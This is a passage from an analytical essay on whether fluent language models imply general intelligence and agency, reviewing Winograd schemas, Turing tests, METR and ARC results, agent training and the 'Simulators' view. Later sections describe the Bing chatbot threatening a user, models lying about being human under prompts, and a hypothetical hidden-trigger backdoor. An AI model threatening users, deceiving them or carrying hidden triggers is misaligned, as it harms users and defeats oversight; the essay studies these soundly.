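The last condition is the hardest to meet. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails it, because pills are never pregnant. A program could work out what "they" refers to just by knowing which nouns go with which adjectives.

As with Bar-Hillel's pair about the pen and the inkstand, the neighbouring words do not reveal the answer, since "big" and "small" apply equally well to trophies and suitcases. To answer both versions, a program seems to need to know that an object must be smaller than a container to fit inside it. Levesque and his colleagues thought that a program that could answer a series of these questions would very probably be thinking in the full sense that people do. This is close to Dennett's quick-probe assumption, with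 an exam in place of free conversation.

At first, the Winograd Schema Challenge looked as hard as its designers had hoped. In a 2016 competition, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, while guessing would have scored about 45%.

Language models solved the schemas without a special method for reasoning about sizes. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, who worked at Google, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and let a language model score the results. One version is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because the trophy is too big" and the other ends with "because the suitcase is too big". The program chooses the candidate *c* that makes the rest of the sentence most probable:

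$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\;P(\text{rest of the sentence}\mid \text{beginning},\,c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "is too big" a probability of 0.012 after "the trophy" and 0.005 after "the suitcase". The program answers "the trophy". If the last word is "small" and the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.010, it answers "the suitcase". The program scores only the words after the candidate because otherwise it would favour the more common noun.

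Trinh and Le's method got about 64% on a standard set of 273 questions. In 2019, researchers got 90% with RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook that they had trained further on tens of thousands of similar questions. In 2020, the larger GPT-3 got 88% without any practice examples. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words and cannot hold a conversation, so it solved most of the schemas without being fluent or close to general intelligence.

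Several groups looked for shortcuts and found them. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 questions contained a clue of the kind the test was meant to exclude. In one, a tree falls through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" removed. People remove fallen trees and repair roofs, so the word "removed" reveals the answer. Trinh and Le's program got about 84% of these questions right, but only about 61% of the others.

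Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed counting a pair of sentences as correct only if the program got both right. When the two sentences in each pair have different answers, a program that always picks the first noun gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. A program that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs on average. Scores fell sharply under this rule, so part of the earlier success had come from programs getting one sentence in a pair right and missing the other, where the answer was reversed.

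The schemas were also on the web, and GPT-3's developers found 132 of the 273 in its training text, though in a different format. GPT-3 scored only 2.6% lower on the questions their overlap check did not flag, so memorization explains little of its result.

In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built a much larger set called WinoGrande. They paid people to write about 44,000 questions, then used a program to remove those that a simple classifier could answer from patterns in the wording. The best models got about 79% on the remaining questions, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 later got 87.5%. The filtering showed that shortcuts had inflated earlier scores, but not that models had learned only shortcuts, because later models came closer to human scores even on questions without the known shortcuts.

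Davis, Morgenstern and others conceded in a 2022 paper that language models had defeated the challenge, but they did not think the winning models had common sense. The outcome counts against the original argument more than against the people who changed their minds about what the test measured. The argument was that no program could answer the questions without the general understanding people use. RoBERTa showed that this was wrong. Engineers had found a way to answer the questions that people had not thought of, as they had with chess.

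### Passing and the three claims

Refuting the ordering claim requires showing that a model was fluent and that it lacked general intelligence. The experiments show that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were fluent in short typed conversations, since ordinary judges could not reliably pick out the human. The evidence that these models lacked general intelligence comes from their scores on other tasks, such as GPT-5's 57% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

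Defenders of the claim can object that the fluency was modest. The persona was a terse teenager, the messages were short, and nobody asked for an opinion on a legal dispute or an hour of careful argument. Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks can make a machine fail but can't make it win, since it has to seem more human than at least half of the real people. This is only partly convincing, because judges relied heavily on style, which could well have decided many games, and a shy nineteen-year-old persona can hide many of a machine's weaknesses. It is fair to conclude that fluent casual conversation arrived before general intelligence, but the tests leave open whether an adult's full range of conversation did too.

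The tests can show very little about the reduction claim. Dennett's quick probe works only if the judge asks probing questions, and in nearly nine games out of ten these judges did not ask about knowledge or reasoning. The win rates also did not match ability. ELIZA, which can only rearrange sentences, roughly tied with GPT-4o, which can write programs and translate. Adding a description of a shy young person to GPT-4.5's prompt doubled its win rate without making it any better at accounting or proofs, so an employer could learn almost nothing from the score about whether it could do a clerk's job. RoBERTa could solve Winograd schemas and do little else, although the schemas were supposed to be more informative because they force a definite answer.

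A model's lying about being human for fifteen minutes is weak evidence of agency, because the goal came from the prompt. Jones and Bergen wrote it into theirs, and the Finnish prompt told ChatGPT to seem like a credible ordinary person. The judge always sent the first message, so the models never started a conversation. Jones and Bergen note that without any prompt, a language model would fail the Turing test for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI.

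## Measurements of what fluent models could and could not do

In March 2025, the month GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test became public, the same model solved none of the puzzles in a new test for AI. People solved 60% of them on average, according to ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that published the test. The same month, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

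Bostrom thought that a machine that understood language would be at most a very short step from one that could do everything else human intelligence can. METR and ARC Prize have tested many fluent models, and their scores can be used to estimate how long that step has taken so far.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR hires experienced software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security specialists, and times them as they do a task as fast as they can. The task's length is the average time of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts the same task six times, inside a program that gives it tools and lets it act in steps. METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance *p* of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

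$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives roughly these horizons for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, based on METR's chart.

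A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

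METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the answer is right. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. The people METR timed were, like new employees, unfamiliar with each project, and someone who already knew it might have needed far less time. METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable because its 2025 and early 2026 tasks were too short to test models at that level properly.

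METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other work, including driving and using a computer. Time horizons grew at similar rates in these domains but started from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the way people share the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the workforce, a reading METR also warns against.

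### The ARC puzzles

ARC Prize's tests began with puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher, published in 2019. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a new rule, so remembering old puzzles helps little. The puzzles contain no words, so a model cannot solve them by repeating what people usually write on a subject.

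For ARC-AGI-2, the harder set from March 2025, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and used puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts, the same number AI systems get. The listed human score of 100% means only that somebody solved each puzzle, so the 60% human average is the fairer comparison for a single model. The AI systems that ARC Prize examined had particular trouble when a shape in the grid worked as a symbol. They checked for symmetry and noticed which pieces were connected, but did not work out that the shape stood for something.

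ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small interactive worlds instead of fixed grids. The player has to discover the rules by trying things.

Chollet built the puzzles to test general problem-solving, but a program can do fairly well on them without much of it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winner of the 2020 contest scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 by generating small candidate programs for each puzzle, while GPT-3 scored 0%. ARC Prize later dropped the puzzles that this kind of search could solve. Companies can also tune their methods to the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how the company Poetiq scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by changing the prompt and the code around the model. An observer objected that the method might be useless for anything else. A score near zero is easier to interpret, because it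 means the model failed at unfamiliar problems that ordinary people can often solve.

### Scores since 2020

The table gives selected scores for fluent models, along with the averages for people who took the ARC tests.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | – | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | – | 5% | – | – |
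| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | 10.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | 53% | 3% or less | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | – | – | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – | – | 62.7% |
| Average person | – | – | 64.2% | 60% | – |

The horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 table, which uses a larger set of tasks than before. METR had earlier put GPT-5 at about 137 minutes, so its estimate rose by more than half when it changed the tasks. In March 2026, it corrected an error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The o3 figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which used the older tasks. These uncertainties matter when comparing two neighbouring models, but they are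 small compared with the overall change.

The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-4o come from a comment by Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the o3 scores, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the GPT-5.5 score. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September 2026. It has also verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that benchmark is no longer much of a test for the best systems.

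Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew by a factor of at least

$$\frac{16\times 60}{3.5}\approx 274$$

or about eight doublings in three years, which is one every four and a half months.

How long the move from fluent language to general ability has taken depends on which model counts as the first fluent one. GPT-3 was already writing convincing short articles in 2020, and six years later, in late 2026, models still lacked general ability. If only conversation counts, the starting point could be GPT-4.5, which passed a Turing test in early 2025. Within two years of that, models were completing software tasks that take people a week.

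Six years is far more warning than the belief had led risk writers to expect, but much less than machine-learning researchers expected in 2016. They predicted 35 years between machines that could write a good school essay and machines that could beat people at everything, and their forecast could still prove right.

### Checkable work and judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The table's figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. It comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site *The Information*. According to the same article, horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take between five and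 six doublings, or about 20 months.

The models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

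Epoch AI, a research institute, got a similar result when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two of the models had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These standards are demanding. Most competent adults could not design a useful test for METR either, so a model that fails at this may still be able to do most intellectual tasks. The results are more informative when compared with what the same generation of models can do on other tasks. A person who could do a week of difficult programming alone would usually have a fair idea of which projects were worth doing.

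*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises the success rates OpenAI has published for its own research agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models.

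METR's curve would lead us to expect much better results. With β = 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete

$$\frac{1}{1+6/40}\approx 87\%$$

of six-hour tasks. The calculation is rough, and OpenAI's figures don't come from a controlled test. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that they may choose harder ones as the models improve. Some requests are also ambiguous or impossible.

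Naam adjusts OpenAI's numbers for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He concludes that the agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's figures imply about 9 minutes. He says that extrapolations from METR's chart give a time 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three times. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because Naam compares the real tasks with an extrapolated horizon rather than one that METR measured.

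The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants it to do. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says that most users' feedback was negative. Working out what someone means is part of using language, and people who thought fluent language required general intelligence expected a machine to have mastered it by the time it could outdo experts.

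### Language and thought in brains and in models

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which includes reasoning and recognising what a speaker intends. In these terms, GPT-4.5 was very strong in formal competence but weak in parts of functional competence.

*Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some people with aphasia can compose music, solve logic puzzles and play chess, which is part of the evidence that language and thought can be separate.

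Aphasia shows that people can think without language, but they might still need thought to speak well. Brain scans help somewhat, because they suggest that the brain uses different machinery for language and thought. Language models test the belief more directly, because they can write fluently while lacking many of the abilities that fluent people have.

According to *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, language may also shape thinking in ways that the tests given to aphasia patients do not cover, both while the brain is developing and in adults. A chess player who loses language at sixty has already spent decades thinking with its help. Language models give this objection some support, because they gained much of their knowledge and some of their reasoning from text alone.

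Mahowald and colleagues called the functional competence of language models "spotty" in an assessment that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but their abilities are still uneven, as OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% show. Developers also still rely on the further training and outside software that the earlier models often needed.

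### What text prediction supplied and what came later

It is hard to say how much ability came from predicting text, because companies rarely publish test scores for base models. Labels can also mislead. ARC Prize calls GPT-4.5 a "pure LLM", and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* groups the model with "base LLMs", but ARC Prize means only that these models answer without a long period of reasoning first. GPT-4.5 is not a base model in the sense used here, because after training it to predict more text than its predecessors, OpenAI (2025) trained it further on example answers and people's ratings.

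OpenAI published one clean comparison for GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7%, and the finished model, after training on people's ratings, averaged 74.0%. Nearly all of the ability those exams measured therefore came from text prediction. This is the best evidence for the reduction claim. The model learned enough law, biology and history to do well, though nobody had taught it each subject separately.

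*ARC-AGI-2* reports that developers increased the scale of base models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, yet scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose only from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4o's 5%. GPT-4.5, a still larger model, got 10.3%. In December 2024, a preview of o3, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, got 75.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that it got 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

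This was not a controlled comparison. OpenAI had trained the preview on the public ARC puzzles, and the version it released the following April scored between 41% and 53%, depending on how long it reasoned. Reinforcement learning also helped some models much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train r1 and r1-zero, which scored about 15.8%, not far above GPT-4.5. The scores seem to have depended on whether a model was trained to reason, how much of that training it received, and how much computation it could use on each puzzle.

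Time horizons fit the same account. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently. A tenfold yearly increase means a doubling time of

$$\frac{12}{\log_2 10}\approx 3.6\ \text{months}$$

while a threefold increase means about 7.6 months. The post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and can no longer expand so quickly. The figures reported in November 2026 do not show a slowdown yet. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. Much of what held agents back was connecting steps that they could already do one at a time.

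Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A program can check a proof or run code in seconds, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. This may explain why models improved so much at code and mathematics but lagged at judgement.

A model's score also depends on the tools and software around it. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

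Better evidence about text prediction itself may be on the way. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model needs an average of *H* bits to encode each token, its perplexity is

$$2^{H}$$

so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Anyone who had both this figure and the test scores of the same base models could see which abilities improve as prediction does.

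For now, the evidence favours a weak version of the reduction claim. Learning to predict text gave models wide knowledge and some skill in many fields, and developers could use much the same methods to build on this in programming, mathematics and science. But getting models to do long tasks took years of work and much more training, so it is hard to say that a fluent machine could "easily" be turned to other work.

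### The argument that general intelligence has already arrived

Some scholars think that the step is already complete. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, answer their own question with yes. The authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, who is a different person from the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests. Their argument, as Erika Johnson summarises it for the University of California, runs roughly like this:

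1. General intelligence does not require superhuman ability, or every feature of human thinking.
2. We recognise general intelligence in people by accumulating evidence, from basic literacy and conversation up to expert work in several fields.
3. The best language models have passed the conversational level and the expert level, which includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems.
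4. Therefore the best language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues do not require a third level, revolutionary scientific discovery, because it is beyond nearly all people. They open with GPT-4.5's 73% score in the Turing test, in the passage reprinted in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They add that models have helped mathematicians prove theorems and have proposed hypotheses that experiments confirmed.

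Much of the case for calling current models generally intelligent is persuasive. People who are bad at puzzles with coloured grids are still considered intelligent, and the average person fails 40% of ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of such puzzles. No person can give competent answers on as many subjects as a current model can. Anyone who had seen these achievements in 2015 would probably have called the system generally intelligent.

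*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if these were the same, though it regards their question itself as the bigger problem. GPT-4 was clearly general in the sense that it was not confined to one kind of task, but people usually expect more of AGI, such as the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. By the stricter standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was only a little over halfway to AGI.

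ARC Prize uses a different standard, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This seems too strict, because one remaining weakness would rule out a system however well it did elsewhere. ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra AGI even after it scored 99.9%.

Chen and colleagues have a more serious problem with their evidence for the expert level. Olympiad problems and doctoral exam questions have checkable answers, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Their expert level also includes competent practical reasoning, and models newer than any they could have considered fell short of Epoch's employee standard and on METR's judgement tasks.

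Their argument does not support the ordering claim either. They place conversation in the lowest of their three levels, so they do not think it is enough to show expert ability. GPT-3 was writing passable news articles five years before any model won an olympiad gold medal. Someone who dates fluency from GPT-4.5's pass could reply that the medals followed within months, so Bostrom's step was as short as he said. That leaves open whether olympiad medals complete the step, since models a year later still could not do the work Epoch expects of its staff.

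## Deployed language models and the question of agency

Even if current models are generally intelligent, as Chen and colleagues argue, it doesn't follow that fluency gave them goals. Many deployed systems now behave like agents. They work on a task for hours, detect when something has gone wrong and try another way. But developers build these systems in stages, so we can ask which stage produced this behaviour.

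### From base model to assistant to agent

Suppose someone types "Book me the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday morning" into three versions of the same system.

The base model has only learned to predict text, so it writes whatever is likely to come next on a page containing this sentence. It might add "and a hotel near the station", a stranger's reply from a travel forum, or the next line of an English lesson for tourists. In an interview with Will Petillo, the AI safety researcher Robert Kralisch calls such a model hard to steer.

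To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give the kinds of replies people rate highly. The assistant treats the sentence as a request. It might explain that it cannot buy tickets, suggest where to look and ask what time the user wants to arrive. It then stops, and does not follow up if the user never answers.

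To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop with tools:

1. A program gives the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes a command, such as a timetable search, or a statement that the job is finished.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The program returns to the first step, unless the job is finished or has reached a time limit.

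If the cheapest ticket has sold out, an agent built on a language model can look for the next cheapest, buy it and check that a confirmation has arrived. The model still only produces text, which the program running it in a loop turns into actions. The program also includes the goal in the model's input at every step.

A loop is easy to write, but it does not make a model good at long tasks. In 2023 enthusiasts put GPT-4 into loops like this one, in projects such as AutoGPT, and the results were disappointing. Developers have since trained models on the tasks themselves, often by reinforcement learning. This changes what training rewards. A base model learns only from text that somebody has already written. The model's own output plays no part, so it gains nothing by writing something now that would help it later. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a whole attempt at a task, and training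 increases the average reward *R* over its attempts:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{attempts}}\,[R(\text{attempt})]$$

Some training rewards an agent only for succeeding at a task. If attempts in which the agent checks for a confirmation tend to succeed, checking becomes more common, even though it earns no reward itself. Only this kind of training directly rewards actions for their eventual results. A base model can still learn to imitate persistence, since people who refuse to give up appear in a lot of text.

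### What agent training adds

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports how one model in the open-source K2-Horizon family behaved in a computer terminal at different points in its training. At the end of mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning, the model completed 37.8% of its tasks. It got stuck in a loop in 12.9% of attempts, often sending the same batch of commands repeatedly. The released model completed 70.2%. After reinforcement learning, the model rarely repeated commands and had begun to wait when the terminal was busy. A final round of training on examples made waiting almost its only response to a stalled terminal.

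*SETA* (2026) describes a similar change in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before reinforcement learning, the model tended to type commands immediately and run into errors repeatedly. When configuring a web server, it passed one of eight tests. Reasoning at length first made its output about eleven times longer, but it still passed only one. After reinforcement learning, it solved the whole task and adapted to obstacles such as a missing administrator command. The improvement therefore did not come simply from longer reasoning.

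The result most relevant to the agency claim is about how well a model keeps to its goal. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares a model with a version of it trained for long tasks. In one task, the models were told to change how a program handled certain characters, but an old test still expected the previous behaviour. The original model treated the new behaviour as a bug and restored the old one. The trained model identified the test as out of date. The training had not explicitly rewarded keeping to the overall goal while working on its parts, so this habit seems to have come from rewarding other things.

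However, reinforcement learning does not improve every part of persistence. *LEGO-RL* (2026) counts what a coding agent did in 420 attempts at the start of training and 420 at the end. The last two rows of the table come from repeated attempts at the same tasks during the first and last thirds of training.

| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
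| Runs the project's tests | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Succeeds in at least one of eight attempts | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Succeeds in all eight attempts | 28.3% | 39.4% |

The agent became much more careful and consistent but hardly any better at recovering from failure, which is close to what people usually mean by persistence. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found a clearer gain in recovery, but recovery was still the weakest skill measured, and the developers suspect that reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to teach it.

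Most of the starting models in these comparisons were not base models in the sense used here. Qwen3-8B could already reason before answering. The starting model in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) had already learned from another model's work, and reinforcement learning then made it explore and correct itself more. The coding agent in *LEGO-RL* already solved nearly two thirds of tasks despite a failed command before training. These studies show that further training strengthens goal-directed behaviour, but they cannot show how little of it a pure text predictor would have.

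*Agent-R²* (2026) follows a small model through two kinds of training. At first the model interacted only shallowly with its environment. Training on examples made it explore for longer, which led to more mistakes but more complete work. Reinforcement learning made it more reliable.

Persistence thus seems to appear gradually. A tuned model run in a loop has some persistence, and training on long tasks makes it reliable. But these agents pursued the outcomes their tasks specified, so none of this shows that an agent has goals of its own.

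### The view in "Simulators"

By the definition used here, a base model is not an agent, but it can write like one. The pseudonymous writer janus tried to explain this in the essay *Simulators*. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts that janus wrote the essay in September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Writers on AI risk had spent the 2010s arguing over which kind of AI would be safest, such as an agent that pursues a goal or an oracle that only answers questions. Janus thought GPT-3 was none of these.

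Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics. The laws govern a student taking an exam, but a wrong answer is the student's mistake. In this comparison, the model is a rule for continuing text, and the beliefs and goals belong to the characters in the text. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. *Where is the Mind* (2026) gives examples of characters that different prompts might produce: a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain and a paranoid conspiracy theorist.

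The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training makes a base model better at predicting text that already exists.
2. The text records people with every sort of goal, and much of it, such as the date on a letter, expresses no goal.
3. A good predictor can therefore write characters with any goals, and it drops a character when the story moves on.
4. So the goals belong to the characters, not to the model.

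If this is right, the agency claim is false for base models, however fluent they are. If a model shared the goals of a villain it was writing, it would be bad at writing a scene in which the villain loses.

Janus also admitted making an assumption much like the ordering claim. Until GPT-3, janus had taken for granted that machines would simulate people richly only after superintelligence, unless someone copied a human brain. Janus had enjoyed playing with earlier programs that wrote nonsense Shakespeare letter by letter, without asking what would happen if they kept improving. This is further evidence that people could use text predictors without thinking about where they might lead.

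*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) develops a similar idea. The people in training dialogues have emotions, beliefs and goals that the text does not label. If *z* stands for a speaker's state, *c* for the conversation so far and *u* for the next remark, an ideal predictor satisfies

$$P(u\mid c)=\sum_z P(z\mid c)\,P(u\mid c,z)$$

A language model might be given a customer's complaint about a lost parcel and have to predict the clerk's reply. If 70% of clerks in comparable conversations are polite and 30% are rude, the model should write a rude reply about 30% of the time. Because it is predicting a mixture of people, its rudeness is not an error. Training it as an assistant removes much of this variety, because users want one consistent voice.

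### Objections to the simulator view

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that "predictor" is a better word than "simulator". Given the opening of an absurd news story about a politician tending bar, a model spreads its probability over all the authors and publications that might have produced it, rather than simulating one particular journalist. In this case, the model gave a fairly high probability to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

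The post's second problem is more serious, because it concerns whether good prediction guarantees good behaviour. Imagine that someone changes a model so that it gives a 1% probability, at every step, to a marker that never occurs in the training text. The other probabilities shrink slightly, which costs

$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 0.0145\ \text{bits}$$

per token, a very small loss. But when the model writes 1,000 tokens of its own, the chance that the marker appears at least once is

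$$1-0.99^{1000}\approx 0.99996$$

After the marker, the model could do anything, because the training text contains no passages with the marker to correct it. Nobody has suggested that ordinary models work like this. The example shows that the training does not rule out hidden goals, even if it gives the model no particular reason to develop them. A more common fault, which the post mentions more tentatively, is that models left to write at length fall into repetition that people would rarely produce.

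Others more firmly reject the idea that language models are simulators. In a comment on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a reader quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying of the essay describing models this way that "the core thesis is wrong". Habryka objected partly that people drew bad conclusions from the essay, for instance that a model which imitates people could never do better than people. That does not follow, since predicting the answer to a printed sum takes arithmetic as well as imitation. The reader also quotes the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who credited the essay with noticing a "huge miss of earlier speculation" but did not think it useful to describe language models as simulating things.

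Janus's defenders reply that the essay describes how the text develops and makes no claim about the machinery that produces it. That is a fair reading of most of the essay, but it also makes the essay less reassuring, because describing a model's text is not enough to determine what happens inside the model.

A separate objection is that a predictor might not remain only a predictor. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* points out that a growing share of web text is about language models or written by them. A model trained on this text will learn to predict itself. If its output affects the world, and descriptions of the result enter the next model's training text, there is a feedback loop between what models write and what they learn. The post argues that something like control could emerge from this loop, though it does not follow that the loop would be directed toward any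 particular outcome.

### The assistant as a lasting character

The simulator view fits base models better than the systems most people use. A character who appears in only one scene has no lasting goals, but developers train the assistant to appear in every conversation. *Where is the Mind* describes the persona selection model, a theory of this training by Marks and colleagues (2026). In this theory, learning to predict text teaches a model to play many characters, and later training makes it mostly play one of them, the Assistant, without erasing the rest.

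Two experimental papers support parts of this theory. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant, even though the stories contained no direct information about what the Assistant is like. For example, if helpful, friendly characters talk about crows whenever a certain cue appears, a helpful, friendly Assistant may start doing so too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models sometimes drift away from the Assistant character, with harmful results in at least one conversation. Limiting how far the model's internal activity moved in a particular direction could reduce the harm.

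The behavior of deployed assistants gives some support to the claim that they are agents. An assistant that refuses to help with a crime, whoever asks, is steering towards the same outcome across conversations, not just doing what the latest prompt implies. But the base model did not have this policy, and developers deliberately gave it to the assistant.

The chatbot that Microsoft launched in its search engine Bing in February 2023 is a harder case, because a fluent model produced a character with apparent aims that neither its users nor its developers had requested. The agency claim would lead us to expect this. Petillo recounts that the chatbot threatened a user after learning his name and recognising him as someone who tested AI systems for weaknesses. It also refused to admit a simple mistake and insisted that it had been a "good Bing". However, it helped when Microsoft limited the length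 of conversations, which suggests that the aims arose within particular conversations and did not carry over from one to the next.

### Is intelligence a package deal?

Some risk writers defend a broader version of the agency claim, in which intelligence is what Turner calls a "package deal". They argue that the same machinery solves hard problems and pursues goals. On this view, nobody could remove the dangerous pursuit of goals and keep a capable tool, because the system finds good plans by searching for whatever best achieves its aim.

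In a forum exchange, Turner argued that language models were making this idea look worse. He pointed to "steering vectors". Researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, one angry and one calm, say, and record the difference *v* between its internal activity in the two cases. They then add a multiple of the difference while the model works on something else:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the model's normal activity at some point inside it, and α sets the strength of the push. This can change how the model behaves while leaving most of its abilities intact. Turner had predicted the result, and he said the person he was arguing with had expected the opposite. He also thought that if training naturally produced one unified goal, it should already have done so in models trained on a wide range of tasks. He argued that models had turned out easier to direct than the older arguments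 implied, a point much like Barnett's about GPT-4 and human values.

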